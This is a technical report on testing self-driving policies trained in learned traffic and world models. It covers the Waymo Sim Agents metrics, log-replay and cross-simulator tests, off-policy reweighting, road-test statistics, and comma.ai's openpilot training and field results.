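A policy's score in the traffic model it trained in is not evidence of how it will drive on a road, because training favors whatever raises that score, including exploiting the model's errors. In a test among recorded cars on Interstate 80, the policy with the lower predicted cost never reached the end of the road. Starting from new scenes doesn't solve the problem, because the same model, with the same errors, still predicts what happens next. Developers therefore have to compare the traffic model with real drivers and test the policy in traffic that was not used in its training.

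### How the Sim Agents Challenge measures realism

The best-known test of traffic models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which the self-driving company Waymo launched in 2023. It covers models that predict positions, not camera images. A model receives a map and about one second of recorded movement, then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times for up to 128 road users. The recording shows only one of many possible futures, so the challenge uses the 32 simulations to estimate how probable the recorded future is.

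Thirty-two samples are too few to estimate the probability of eight seconds of traffic as a whole, so *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert et al., 2023) divides the problem into nine measures. Four describe motion: linear speed, linear acceleration, angular speed, and angular acceleration. Three describe interaction: the distance to the nearest object, the time to a collision at current speeds, and whether a collision occurs. The last two are the distance to the edge of the road and whether the road user leaves it.

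For each road user and each measure, a computer sorts the simulated values into bins and calculates the share in each bin. Suppose the driver behind the merging car was travelling at 24.5 metres per second at some moment, and 40 per cent of her simulated speeds fall into the same bin. The likelihood for that moment is then 0.4. With $p_t$ for the likelihood at step $t$ and $T$ for the number of steps, the score for the measure is the geometric mean

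$$m = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big).$$

If the likelihood is 0.4 for half of the steps and 0.1 for the other half, $m$ is 0.2, while an ordinary average would be 0.25. The geometric mean penalises a model more heavily for behaviour that it rarely simulates. Collisions have only two bins, so if a car had no collision in the recording but collides in two of the 32 simulated futures, its likelihood is 30/32, or about 0.94.

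The overall realism score is a weighted average of the measures. In the original version, collisions and road departures counted twice as much as the others. Even 32 exact copies of the recorded future scored only 0.722, because the bins pool the values from all eight seconds. An accelerating car's speeds are spread over several bins, so no single bin has a likelihood of 1. The pooling also means that a simulated driver can brake a second later than the recorded one without lowering the score much.

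The realism score differs from the distance to the recorded path. MVTE, which won the 2023 challenge, was on average 3.86 metres from the recorded positions. A simpler model that repeated its most likely future 32 times was 2.50 metres away on average, but its realism score was 0.575, compared with 0.645 for MVTE. The score rewards a range of plausible futures, which policy training also needs.

The current metric dates from 2025. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, it adds a measure for running red lights and calculates the time to collision only for vehicles. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists selected test scores from the 2025 leaderboard:

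| Traffic model | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Every road user keeps its speed and direction | 0.3985 |
| VBD (diffusion) | 0.7200 |
| TrajTok (tokens) | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 (tokens) | 0.7855 |
| The recorded future itself | 0.8330 |

*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly higher score of 0.7867. Its table recalculates older entries with the 2025 weights, assuming that models from earlier years never ran a red light, and gives TrajTok 0.7861. The two tables' scores for TrajTok differ by more than RLFTSim's lead over it, so the order of the top entries means little. Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026, but its *Challenges* page invites researchers to keep submitting models to the leaderboards.

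### What a high realism score leaves open

A serious error in a rare situation hardly changes the score. Suppose the challenge scores ten road users per scene, and one scene in 200 contains a contested merge. If the rear driver in those merges reacts so badly that her average likelihood falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the overall score drops by 0.6/(10 × 200), or 0.0003, which is the gap between SMART-R1 and TrajTok.

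The realism score can also favour traffic that drives worse. Cornelisse and colleagues trained SMART on 52 days of human driving data, and it scored 0.755, against 0.725 for their self-play policy with a little human data. Yet SMART had more collisions and completed fewer of its drives. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore also reports the share of scenes that contain an abnormal event and the share of moving road users involved in one. The two rates can differ greatly. If 1 per cent of road users behave abnormally, independently of each other, a scene with 30 road users has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one who does.

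Ahmadi and colleagues used the realism score as the reward for training a traffic model. This raised the score on the validation set from 0.7804 to 0.7830, while a reward that only penalised collisions and road departures lowered it to 0.7786. They caution that the leading scores may have levelled off partly because the metric is inadequate. Training on the metric can also raise a traffic model's score without making the model more realistic in other ways, much as a policy can exploit a traffic model.

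For policy training, the test's main limitation is that the entrant's model also drives the ego car, and the score compares the result with a human drive. A policy that forces its way into short gaps creates situations that rarely occur in the test. The rules require entrants to predict the ego car separately from the other road users at each step, so another policy could in principle drive it, but the test doesn't score the traffic with another policy in control. Montali and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing with ego policies the entrants haven't seen. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in ReactSim-Bench, where altered ego paths caused far more collisions.

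Some entrants also simulated several futures and discarded those with collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this filtering can remove collisions caused by the ego car. In policy training, the reward would then not penalize the policy for those collisions.

### Testing the model where the policy drives

Developers can first run the new policy in the traffic model and record which situations it creates. For example, the gap might be shorter than 15 metres in 30 per cent of the policy's merges, compared with 1 per cent of human merges. The model's average accuracy over human merges would then barely reflect its accuracy in short gaps, so developers need to score that separately, using held-out human merges into such gaps. Two such merges would be too few for a useful estimate.

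Developers next let the policy merge in a supervised car and record how the drivers behind it respond. The traffic model receives the scene up to each decision, without the ego car's later movement, and predicts what the rear driver will do. Developers then compare the predicted probabilities with how often drivers yielded. In 40 merges where the model predicts a 90 per cent chance that the rear driver will yield, about 36 drivers should yield, give or take about two. If drivers actually yield only half the time, the expected number is 20, give or take about three.

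The check against real traffic should cover both short predictions from real scenes and whole rollouts. A model may predict the rear driver's first reaction correctly and still get the end of the merge wrong because of compounding error. The results also apply only to the policy that produced the merges. After another round of training, the policy may merge into different gaps, so the model needs to be tested again on those.

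### Open-loop error on held-out recordings

The easiest way to test the policy is to compare its output with what a human driver did in recordings held out from training. The measure may be the difference in acceleration at one moment or the distance between the planned path and the human's path several seconds later.

This test can expose a policy that has learned to push into gaps where recorded drivers wait. It doesn't show what would have happened if the policy had entered the gap, and it counts a reasonable alternative to the human's choice as an error. It also misses the copycat behaviour that Zhou and colleagues found, because a planner that continues the car's past movement will usually stay close to the human path.

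Studies comparing this test with closed-loop driving give little reason to rely on it. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues tested camera-based policies on recordings and in the CARLA simulator. They found that two policies with the same prediction error could drive very differently, although better-chosen test data and error measures improved the correlation between error and driving performance. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner and colleagues used nuPlan, where planners work from the positions of road users, and found that methods that predicted the human path well could do badly once they controlled the car.

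### Driving among recorded cars

The simplest closed-loop test of a policy uses log replay. *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* (Osiński, Miłoś and colleagues, 2020) uses it to rebuild recorded motorway lane changes and roundabout drives inside CARLA. The policy replaces the recorded driver and must complete the same manoeuvre, but it can take a different path.

They chose replay partly because at least one solution always exists, which is to drive roughly as the recorded driver did. They also worried that if simulated traffic reacted too readily, the policy would learn to change lanes immediately because other cars would always yield. Replay exposes a policy that has learned to cut in and rely on the rear driver to brake, because the replayed car keeps going and hits it.

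Replay misses the opposite exploit, in which the policy uses a gap that the rear driver opened for someone else. Replay also produces false alarms, because real drivers would have avoided some of the collisions. Developers therefore need to examine each collision in which the ego car is hit from behind, or count these separately from collisions in which it hits something ahead.

### Driving among reactive cars

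nuPlan also offers tests in which the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model. These cars brake when the ego car moves in front of them, so this version reduces false alarms. But it may also reward a policy for relying on others to brake. It catches exploits that depend on a quirk of the learned traffic, such as a car that vanishes or slows for no reason, but not a general expectation that others will yield.

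A high nuPlan score may be weak evidence that a planner can interact with other traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) shows that a simple planner called PDM can largely solve nuPlan's standard test set. PDM generates 15 proposals for following the lane at different speeds, checks them for collisions and selects the best. It assumes that other cars keep their speed, and it can't change lanes.

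Distelzweig and colleagues therefore selected 1,000 scenes with dense traffic, merges and unprotected turns from Waymo's recordings. They tested each planner in several kinds of traffic. A scene scores zero if the ego car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal, and otherwise up to 100 for comfort and lane keeping. The average scores included:

| Planner | Rule-based traffic | Self-play traffic | SMART traffic | Log replay |
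|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 23.99 | 29.06 | 30.43 | 20.60 |
| Self-play policy | 46.69 | 59.53 | 48.50 | 38.81 |
| SMART | 27.72 | 33.29 | 36.20 | 37.65 |
| PDM, with the self-play policy as fallback | 48.49 | 59.37 | 54.09 | 41.66 |

The self-play policy's score falls by about a third between the traffic it trained in and log replay. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it has overfitted to its training opponents. However, PDM's score falls too, by 29 per cent, although PDM never trained in self-play traffic, so part of the drop arises because self-play traffic is easier for both planners. The comparison with SMART traffic is stronger evidence for overfitting, because the self-play policy scores 11 points lower there than in self-play traffic, while PDM scores slightly higher. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, both planners' scores fall by about the same amount between self-play traffic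 and log replay, 10.9 points for the self-play policy and 10.1 for PDM.

A cross-test needs a control because a lower score in new traffic may mean either that the policy exploited the old traffic or that the new traffic is harder. A planner trained in neither kind of traffic helps separate the two explanations.

More realistic traffic can also change which planner scores best. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) summarises work by Hagedorn and colleagues, who replaced nuPlan's rule-based cars with learned ones. The planners' scores fell by different amounts, and their ranking changed. *nuPlan-R*, which uses diffusion models for the other cars, found that learned planners do better relative to rule-based ones in more realistic traffic.

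The scoring rules can also cause errors. Some compare the ego car with the recorded human drive, which penalises a planner for choosing another safe route. This matters more as traffic becomes more reactive, because the other cars may no longer leave room for the recorded path. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) points out that nuPlan's measures are mostly thresholds and safety checks, which can reveal unsafe driving but not driving that would surprise a human.

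### Training in one kind of traffic and testing in another

Few experiments vary the training traffic while keeping the test the same. In *LCSim*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) trained four policies, each with a different kind of traffic, on 4,000 Waymo scenes and tested them on 400 other scenes with log replay. One policy trained with recorded traffic. The other three trained with traffic from a diffusion model that predicts positions, run without guidance, with guidance towards gentle driving, or with guidance towards hostile driving.

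The gentle style came from about 400 hours of driving in the Yizhuang area of Beijing, where drivers accelerated less sharply and kept larger gaps than those in Waymo's American recordings. In the hostile version, nearby cars moved closer to the ego car. The results on the 400 test scenes were:

| Traffic during training | Collisions (%) | Off road (%) | Route completed (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
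| Recorded | 15.71 | 4.24 | 84.98 | 51.31 |
| Diffusion model, no guidance | 12.06 | 3.01 | 84.76 | 52.75 |
| Diffusion model, gentle | 32.28 | 3.52 | 59.06 | 21.52 |
| Diffusion model, hostile | 8.72 | 15.49 | 83.88 | 33.53 |

Training in the unguided model raised the success rate by 1.4 percentage points and reduced collisions by about a quarter compared with training in recorded traffic, even though the test used recorded traffic. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater variety, since it can generate different movements from the same starting scene. The result supports training in a learned traffic model, but the gain in success is small.

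Training in gentle traffic more than doubled the collision rate, probably because the policy had learned to expect more room than it had in the test traffic. But the diffusion model also supplied the routes that the policy followed in training, so gentle driving affected those too. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low share of the route completed to this. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the failure came from the other drivers' behaviour alone.

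The policy trained in hostile traffic had the fewest collisions, so a developer who looked only at collisions would have selected it. But it left the road in 15 per cent of the scenes, mostly by swerving away from other cars.

LCSim tested all four policies in the same traffic, which is only part of a full cross-test, where every policy would be tested in all four kinds of traffic. If the policy trained in gentle traffic did well there and badly in the other three, while the other policies did well in all four, this would strongly suggest that it relies on gentle drivers.

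### Changing the simulator

Testing in a different simulator also changes the vehicle physics, the road maps and sometimes the camera images. Such a test revealed weaknesses in the policies that Sisask and colleagues trained without varied steering and acceleration, and in the walking policies from *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*.

This test detects when a policy relies on errors that only the training simulator makes. It misses errors that both simulators share, such as the 90 per cent yielding rate in the merge example, which any traffic model fitted to the same recordings would learn. For an independent test, using different recordings matters at least as much as using a different network design.

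A poor result in CARLA also needs careful interpretation, because its programmed drivers are no more human than those in a learned model and its images differ from real ones. A camera-based policy may fail there only because it doesn't recognise the computer-generated cars. Osiński and colleagues partly avoid the problem with the drivers by using recorded movements in CARLA, but this brings back traffic that can't react.

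### Approximating a drive from recorded images

Closed-loop tests of camera-based policies are difficult because the recording doesn't contain the images that the car would have seen from another position. The NAVSIM benchmark, introduced in 2024, doesn't need to generate these images because the policy plans a path for the next four seconds using real camera images from one moment. A simulator then moves the car along this path among the recorded road users, and a scoring program checks the drive for collisions, departures from the road, lack of progress and discomfort.

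NAVSIM can detect a plan that would hit another car within four seconds, even if a world model would have made that car vanish. But the policy plans only once, so it never has to correct its own mistakes. The other cars also don't react to the new path, so the test misses the same failures that log replay does.

The successor, NAVSIM v2, adds a second stage. Before the test, the developers use a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene to generate images from positions near the recorded path. The policy plans again from these images, and positions close to the end of its first plan count more. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across planners, the method's scores explained about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop simulation scores, compared with 70 per cent for the best earlier open-loop method. This makes it a useful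 substitute for a slower simulation, but the figure does not directly measure how well the scores predict driving on a road, because the closed-loop scores also came from a simulator.

### Reweighting recorded drives

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from drives that somebody else made, without simulating anything. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded drives that the new policy would have been likely to produce. With $\pi$ for the new policy, $\pi_h$ for the human drivers and $R_i$ for the return of recorded drive $i$, the estimate from $n$ drives is

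$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_h(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}.$$

Suppose the new policy is 10 per cent more likely than the human driver to choose each action in a drive. The ratio is then 1.1 at each of the merge's 80 steps, and the drive's weight is 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,000. If the ratio is 0.9 at every step, the weight is about 0.0002. A single drive can therefore outweigh thousands of others, and the estimate depends on whether that drive happened to go well.

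The effective number of drives is roughly $n$ divided by the average squared weight. Suppose humans accelerate at half of all steps and otherwise hold their speed, choosing independently each time. If the new policy accelerates 55 per cent of the time, the average squared ratio per step is 1.01. Over 80 steps this compounds to 2.2, so 1,000 recorded drives count as about 450. If the policy accelerates 75 per cent of the time, the ratio per step is 1.25, which compounds to 57 million. The method therefore works only for policies that hardly differ from human drivers, and reinforcement learning usually produces policies that differ more.

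Developers can shorten the product by treating the whole merge as one decision. In the merge example, humans merged in half of the 1,000 encounters, so for a policy that always merges each recorded merge has a weight of 2 and each decision to wait has a weight of 0. The estimate is

$$\frac{2 \times 450 \times 1 + 2 \times 50 \times (-1)}{1{,}000} = 0.8.$$

The flawed traffic model predicted exactly this value. Reweighting assumes that the recorded state contains everything the human used to decide, but here it lacks the headlight signal. Reweighting can catch a traffic model that contradicts the recorded outcomes of common manoeuvres, but it can't detect a hidden cue. It also can't evaluate manoeuvres that humans never chose, because there are no drives to reweight. Doubly robust methods add a learned value estimate to reduce the influence of extreme weights, but they can't recover information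 that the recordings lack.

### What only a road test can decide

The 1,000 encounters fit two explanations. Either the drivers who yielded had already decided to and signalled it, or they yielded in response to the merge. The next table gives the value of always merging according to each test, where a merge scores 1 if the other driver yields and −1 otherwise. Waiting scores 0.3 in every test.

| Test | Drivers decided in advance | Drivers respond to the merge |
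|---|---|---|
| Learned traffic model | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reweighted recordings | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Log replay | 0 | 0 |
| Rule that makes every rear driver brake in time | 1 | 1 |
| Merges on the road | 0 | 0.8 |

Each test without real drivers gives the same result in both columns, so none of them can show which explanation is true. A disagreement between the tests still shows that the policy's value depends on how the rear driver reacts. Two tests that agree, such as the learned model and the reweighted recordings, may share the same flaw.

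Road tests usually begin on a closed track, where professional drivers can act as the rear driver. They can yield in one trial and close the gap in the next to test whether the policy detects the difference. Track tests don't measure how often ordinary drivers yield or close the gap, and drivers who know about the test may pay more attention than usual. Estimating those frequencies requires supervised driving in public traffic.

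Rare accidents need far more driving than ordinary reactions. If an accident has probability $p$ in each mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$, or approximately $e^{-pn}$. The highest rate compatible with an accident-free test at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

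A thousand miles without an accident shows only that the accident rate is below about 3 per thousand miles. In general, the bound is about 3/$n$, where $n$ is the number of miles or merges tested. One accident during the test raises it to about 4.7/$n$.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, applies this reasoning to traffic deaths. About 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so an automated fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. Even that figure holds only if the software and the mix of roads stay the same. Each new policy may have a different accident rate, and miles driven on easy motorways provide little evidence about safety at merges.

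Developers therefore also count more frequent events, such as the safety driver taking over or the car behind braking hard. Suppose 2 per cent of human merges make the rear driver brake hard. If the policy's merges do so twice as often, developers need about 1,100 merges by humans and as many by the policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Hard braking doesn't translate directly into accidents, but a policy that had learned to rely on others to make room would cause it. A road test can still miss an exploit that appears only in rare conditions, and when a safety driver intervenes early, developers can't see what would have happened.

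### A protocol for the merging policy

Before testing, the developers freeze the policy and write down what result would stop it at each stage. They keep two policies for comparison, one that imitates human drivers and one that always waits for a large gap. The new policy might then go through these stages:

1. **Score in the training model.** In the merge example, always merging scores 0.8, imitation 0.55 and waiting 0.3. The comparison only confirms that training raised the score.
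2. **A second traffic model.** The developers fit a model of a different design to recordings from other roads and days. They compare the new policy's lead over imitation in both models. If the lead shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05, most of it probably depended on the first model.
3. **Recorded and rule-based traffic.** They run all three policies on held-out merges. With log replay, always merging falls to 0 while waiting stays at 0.3, which reverses their order. The developers then examine the scenes responsible and find that nearly all the failures involve a rear driver who doesn't brake.
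4. **Another simulator.** They compare completed merges and road departures with normal and reduced tyre grip, and with a short delay in the controls. A large drop would suggest that the policy depends on the exact physics of its training simulator.
5. **Silent operation.** The policy runs in a car that a human drives, without controlling it. The developers compare the gaps it would take with the gaps the human takes. This is an open-loop test, but it uses the real sensors and shows how often the policy would enter gaps that the recordings hardly cover.
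6. **Test track.** Professional drivers yield in half of the trials and refuse in the other half. The comparison is between the policy's behaviour in the two halves. A policy that merges equally often in both has not learned to recognise a driver's intention, and its developers should send it back to training.
7. **Supervised merges on one slip road.** Within limits set by the safety driver, the car decides at random whether to take an acceptable gap. The developers compare the share of drivers who yield with the traffic model's prediction, for which 40 merges may be enough to tell 50 per cent from 90. They then compare hard braking behind the policy with hard braking behind human drivers on the same slip road, which takes more than a thousand merges of each kind.
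8. **Staged release.** A few cars use the policy on that slip road, and the developers add cars and roads only while the upper bound on the collision rate stays below the limit for the next step. After 3,000 merges without a collision, the bound is about 0.1 per cent, and after 30,000 it is about 0.01 per cent. If they change the policy, they repeat the earlier stages and start a new count.

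## How have such policies performed on real roads?

The best-documented road results come from comma.ai, whose driver-assistance software, openpilot, runs on a device attached to the windscreen of an ordinary car and requires the driver to supervise it. Since 2021 the company has trained openpilot's policies in simulators, at first with altered recordings and later with a world model that generates camera images. These policies imitate human driving instead of maximising a reward, so their record is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it may seem.

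### Moving the camera in a recorded scene

A policy that only imitates recordings doesn't learn to correct its own mistakes. In *Imitation Learning*, George Hotz, the founder of comma.ai, recalls an early policy that drifted out of position after about ten seconds (geohot, 2023). Recorded drivers nearly always stay close to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. To teach the policy to steer back, the company needed images of what the camera would have seen from elsewhere in the lane.

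Its earlier simulator produced them by *re-projection*. A computer estimates the distance to every point in a recorded image, places the points in three dimensions and calculates how they would look from, say, half a metre further left. It then fills in the areas the original camera couldn't see. Random disturbances push the simulated car off the human driver's path, and the policy learns to steer back.

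*Learning to Drive from a World Model* lists several limits of re-projection. Errors in the estimated distances distort the new image, the filled-in areas look wrong, and reflections and headlights cause problems at night. These errors grow as the simulated car moves away from its recorded position, so the company usually kept it within four metres. Four metres sideways is more than the width of a lane, but a car that brakes at 2 m/s² falls four metres behind its recorded position in two seconds. Re-projection also treats the scene as static, so, as in log replay, the driver in the next lane doesn't react if the ego car swerves towards her.

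### Reading the answer from the distortion

Policies trained this way learned to steer by distortions in the simulated images, which was easier than using the road itself. The company calls this cheating. If the simulator moves the car half a metre to the left, the policy should steer half a metre to the right, but the image is also distorted in a way that depends on that same half metre. A policy can therefore learn to measure the distortion and steer against it. Images from a real road contain no such distortion, so the policy behaves as if it were already on the right path and lets the car drift.

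One of its countermeasures is a limit on how much information about each image reaches the part of the network that plans the path. The current form of the limit dates from *openpilot 0.9.0*, released in 2022. An earlier version penalised information during training, but it restricted the amount only on average and needed careful tuning. The newer version scales the list of $n$ features that describe an image to a fixed size and adds random noise. The features can then carry at most

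$$C = \frac{n}{2}\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$$

bits, where SNR is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. The company chose the noise so that $C$ is about 700 bits per frame. With 1,024 features, for example, the noise would need about 63 per cent of the signal's power. For comparison, a pair of colour images of 128 by 256 pixels, the input size of the company's later world model, contains about 1.6 million bits before compression.

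A limit of 700 bits can't prevent cheating by itself, because stating the car's position to the nearest ten centimetres within an eight-metre range takes fewer than seven bits. In 2021 the company trained the image network on unaltered recordings, which contain no distortion, and froze it before the simulated driving began. This training favours features that help to predict the human's path, so the limit leaves little capacity for anything else.

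The company also tested policies on images re-projected with different distance-estimation algorithms, to check whether any policy was exploiting flaws in the simulator. A policy that had learned to exploit one algorithm's flaws should drive worse with another. Like any test in a second simulator, this one misses flaws that both simulators share.

### Conditioning a world model on the future

The world model replaces re-projection with generated images. It compresses the camera images and uses diffusion to generate the next frame from the recent compressed frames and the ego car's movement. It also outputs a plan, the path the ego car should take from its present position, which is the policy's training target.

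If the world model predicted that plan from past frames alone, the original problem would return, because the world model also learns from human drivers who seldom left the middle of the lane. The company therefore also gives it frames from later in the recording, a method it calls *future anchoring*. If a disturbance moves the car half a metre to the left, the later frames still show it back in its lane, and the world model generates images and a plan that lead there. The policy must learn to produce the same plan from past images alone, so the method is in effect DAgger with the world model as the expert.

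Anchoring suits this purpose, but it would cause problems in reinforcement learning. In one example published with *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, a generated traffic light turns green because the later frames require it. Suppose a policy merged into a short gap and the later frames showed the ego car driving safely in the motorway lane. The world model would have to generate a rear driver who made room, even if a real driver would not have. A policy rewarded for clean merges would learn that merging always works. comma.ai's policies instead learn to reproduce the path of a human who did end up safely in the lane, and they receive no reward for clean merges.

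Another difficulty was that errors compounded in long rollouts. The remedy, *noise augmentation*, adds random noise to the past frames during training and gives the network the noise level. The network learns to generate a clean frame from imperfect ones and depends less on fine detail that may be wrong. This reduces the effects of the problem more than it addresses the cause. In *Autonomy*, Harald Schäfer, the company's head of autonomy, says that the simulator still learns one step at a time and that longer simulations can diverge. He would prefer to train it on whole rollouts and reward it for realistic ones, but describes reinforcement learning methods as "in their infancy".

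The generated images also follow the ego car's movements less exactly than re-projected images, in which the new camera position is correct by construction. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* reports that when the researchers commanded a sideways deviation, the world model produced only part of it. Many of the world models tested on accident videos had the same fault. It matters less here because the policy learns from the plan, not from the outcome of its own movements.

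### Results in tests and in users' cars

The 2025 paper compares a policy trained only on recordings (off-policy training) with one trained in the re-projection simulator and one trained in the world model. The closed-loop tests took place in simulation, where each policy had 24 trials of returning to the middle of the lane and 20 of completing a lane change.

| Training | Lane centring | Lane changes | Open-loop error |
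|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Re-projection | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy with the lowest open-loop error drove by far the worst, another case in which open-loop scores were misleading. The results for the two simulators in the table differ by only one failed lane change, which is too little to show that either is better. Perfect scores in so few trials don't establish reliability either. A policy that failed 11 per cent of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of passing all 24 lane-centring trials.

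The researchers then gave the two simulator-trained policies to 500 users for about two months. The system was engaged for 48.10 per cent of the distance driven with the re-projection policy and 52.49 per cent with the world-model policy. So the world-model policy, trained entirely on generated images, worked in real cars, and drivers were at least as willing to use it as the re-projection policy.

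Engagement is a poor measure of how well a policy drives, though. Drivers switch the system on where they expect it to work, so engagement depends on the roads they travel. It also rises when drivers trust the system too much, and it doesn't measure collisions, near misses or hard braking by the car behind. The difference of 4.4 percentage points could also partly reflect which users had which policy. If the users formed two equal groups, and engagement varied between individuals with a standard deviation of 25 points, chance would typically produce a difference of about 2.2 points.

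A more basic limitation is that the policies only steered, while a separate adaptive cruise controller handled the speed. Choosing a gap in a merge depends mostly on when to accelerate or brake, and other drivers also respond most to those actions. The field test therefore provides good evidence about lane keeping but almost none about how the policy would negotiate with traffic.

### From openpilot 0.10 to 0.11

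The company moved its regular releases to the new method in stages. In *openpilot 0.10*, from 2025, the world model began supplying the policy's target actions. Previously, a hand-written optimisation program had calculated how to return the car from its current state to the human path, and engineers had to tune how aggressively it did so. Version 0.10 still used re-projection to produce the training images.

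*openpilot 0.10.3* describes a change to the disturbances that was needed to use generated images as well. Simulated drives used to begin with the car already displaced from the human's path, which re-projection can render from the first frame. The world model starts from real frames, which show the car where the human drove it, so the disturbances now start at zero and build up.

In 2026 *openpilot 0.11* became the first release whose policy learned from both images and plans generated by the world model. The company believes this release is the first robot sold to ordinary users to be trained entirely in a learned simulation. Users in the earlier field test had already driven with a policy trained this way. A separate image network, which doesn't learn from the policy's rollouts, still detects the car ahead as a fallback.

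The world model has two billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, or nearly five years. It takes two seconds of past images and one second of future images as input and simulates up to seven seconds in between, at five frames per second. Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of a commanded movement on the generated image, makes the model follow the ego car's movements more closely. One graphics processor generates 12.2 frames per second, or about 2.4 seconds of driving for every second of computing. At that speed, a thousand processors would take eight or nine days to simulate the 57 years of experience used to train one of Sisask and colleagues' self-play policies.

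The main benefit the company reports is better speed control. Re-projection allowed only small changes in speed, so earlier policies had seen few examples of accelerating to a suitable speed and did not reliably drive at that speed on motorways. The new policy does this better in the company's simulated tests. Users of the pre-release version also now choose the policy's speed control more often than conventional cruise control. These are the company's own observations, and people who install pre-release software are probably more enthusiastic than most drivers.

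The release notes for *openpilot 0.11* also claim in general that a policy "won't cheat" as long as it is smaller than its simulator, apparently because a small network can't learn all the peculiarities of a much larger one and has to rely on general features of driving. But a policy can exploit a simulator without learning all of it. In the merge with the hidden headlight signal, the policy could be a single number, the probability of merging, and training would still push that number towards 1 because the model overrates merging. This would happen whatever the size of the traffic model, and the theorem on reversed rankings applies to large models too.

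The claim is more plausible for the kind of cheating the company had seen before. A better simulator leaves fewer regular distortions for a policy to exploit, and the company found that image quality improves with more parameters and more data. But this doesn't show that the policy should be small. To test the claim, the company could train policies of several sizes in world models of several sizes and compare how much each policy's driving worsens outside the world model it was trained in. The release notes include no such comparison.

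The openpilot result would not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, even if no openpilot policy ever exploited its world model's errors again. An imitating policy is trained to match a target action at every step, so it gains nothing by reaching a situation that the world model overrates. Training a policy to maximise reward pushes it towards those situations. On Interstate 80, minimising a predicted cost in a learned model failed where imitation could succeed.

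### An open investigation into crashes

On 21 September 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into comma.ai's devices after five crashes that killed three people and injured eleven. The cars may have failed to detect or respond to stopped or slow vehicles in their lane. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that in one fatal crash, a Toyota in Louisiana hit a parked police car with its emergency lights on. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of comma.ai's software modified by outside developers.

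The investigation is at a preliminary stage. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), points out that a device can be switched on without openpilot controlling the car, and that on some models the manufacturer's own cruise control does the braking. Nothing published so far connects the crashes to the way the policies were trained. But the crashes concern the car's response to other vehicles, which a separate controller handled in the 2025 field test and which an engagement figure would not measure. Comparing the five crashes with ordinary driving would also require knowing how far people have driven with the system in control.

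### Reinforcement learning on a full-size car

*Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, comes closer to reinforcement learning as this report describes it. Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021) trained policies to follow and overtake another car, using images re-projected from about 30 minutes of recordings in an indoor garage and an hour on rural roads. They inserted computer-generated cars into the recorded scenes and adjusted the lighting to match. The policy takes camera images as input and controls only the steering.

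The reward for staying in lane was

$$R_{\text{lane}} = 1 - \Big(\frac{q}{Z}\Big)^2,$$

where $q$ is the distance from the recorded path and $Z$ the largest distance allowed. Other terms rewarded passing the car ahead and penalised jerky steering and getting too close. A rollout ended if the car strayed further than $Z$, because the re-projected images deteriorate there. The researchers trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

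Wang and colleagues then put the policies in a Lexus without further training. They report successful overtaking on a test track that was absent from the training data, which shows that a policy trained for a reward on altered recordings can steer a real car. The car drove at about 15 kilometres per hour, half the speed at which the researchers had recorded the data, with a safety driver ready to take over. In 1,000 simulated trials in each setting, the policy's closest distance to the other car averaged only about 20 centimetres, and interventions became much more frequent when the other car drove faster.

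The other car in training followed a scripted path and ignored the ego car. The policy could exploit flaws in the images, but there was no learned driver model that might yield too readily. The study used a reward but no learned model of traffic, so it tested something different from comma.ai's field test, which used a learned model and no reward.

### What larger companies have disclosed

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, announced a world model in February 2026. The model is adapted from Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera images and lidar (laser distance) data. Engineers can change what the ego car does, rearrange other road users or request rare events such as a tornado. The company published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving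 scenarios* (2026).

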